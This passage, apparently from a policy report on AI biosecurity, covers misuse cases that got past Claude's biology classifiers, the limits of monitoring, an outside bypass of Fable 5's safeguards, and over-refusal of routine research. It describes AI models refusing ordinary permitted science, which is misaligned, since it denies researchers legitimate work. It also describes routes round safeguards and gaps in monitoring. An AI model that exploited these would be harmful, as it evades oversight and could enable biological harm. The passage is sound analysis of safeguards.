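In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. When safeguards block a biology question to the stronger Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 answers instead, so a blocked user may still get capable help.

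The last two cases concerned toxins. Both users were specialists studying new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. The classifier hardly interfered because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic banned both users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude.

Monitoring can catch what a classifier misses because it looks at many messages together. If each message has a chance d of raising suspicion, independently of the others, then after n messages

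chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is only 0.1 percent, 3,000 messages give a 95 percent chance. But the company has to keep the messages and know that they come from the same person. Resellers mix their customers' messages together, and some business services store no conversations.

These cases can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and nobody knows how many others it missed. In a separate check of 30 days of use linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse. It also says that, to its knowledge, no other company has published evidence of this kind, so for now the public evidence comes from one developer.

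### Outside evaluation and release decisions

There seems to be no public example of an outside biology evaluation that stopped or delayed a model's release. AISI works with developers to improve their safeguards, so its testing may well have changed how companies release models. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 to review for some risks, but disclosed no such review of chemical and biological risk.

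The clearest case of outsiders changing a model's availability came after release and mainly concerned cybersecurity. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other models, including an open-weight one, could find the same vulnerability, in effect arguing that the marginal risk was small. The government later lifted the restrictions amid reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*.

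A government can therefore take a model off the market because of an outside finding, but a company can follow GV-3.2-001 and still ignore what outside evaluators find.

### The cost to legitimate research

The same safeguards also hinder scientists. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company said it used a very broad classifier so that everyone else could use the model weeks or months sooner. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers.

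The August update that cut these blocks by about 85 percent mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether more of them now get through.

Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer whom LatchBio quotes, described his daily experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a scientist reports more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine tasks. The scientist argues that such limits hurt most in countries like Brazil, where software, reagents and computing are already harder to get. These are individual complaints, but the refusal rates LatchBio reports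 suggest they are not unusual.

Developers mostly accept the criticism. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic defended "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. OpenAI acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main answer is trusted access, which gives vetted users a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a specialized model that eligible organizations anywhere have been able to use since September. Vetted organizations can also apply to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. Anthropic has a verification program for life scientists. It is also setting up a program with the US government for its strongest models, and said in August that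 it had enrolled the first participants.

Trusted access makes sense because a classifier screens only the request, while vetting can also cover who is asking and what safety controls their institution has. It could reduce the burden on researchers without opening the model to everyone. But OpenAI's programs are for organizations, and its special access program requires an existing service agreement, so they may not help an independent scientist or a small university. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it accepts or how long they wait.

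Vetting is also hardest for users like the scientists Anthropic described in September. Several had institutions and state-supported projects behind them, which could look much like a good application on paper. Anthropic notes that thousands of people in the Soviet biological weapons program believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. Checking only the person would miss this, so a vetting program would also have to examine the institution and the project, and keep monitoring how people use the model after they get access.
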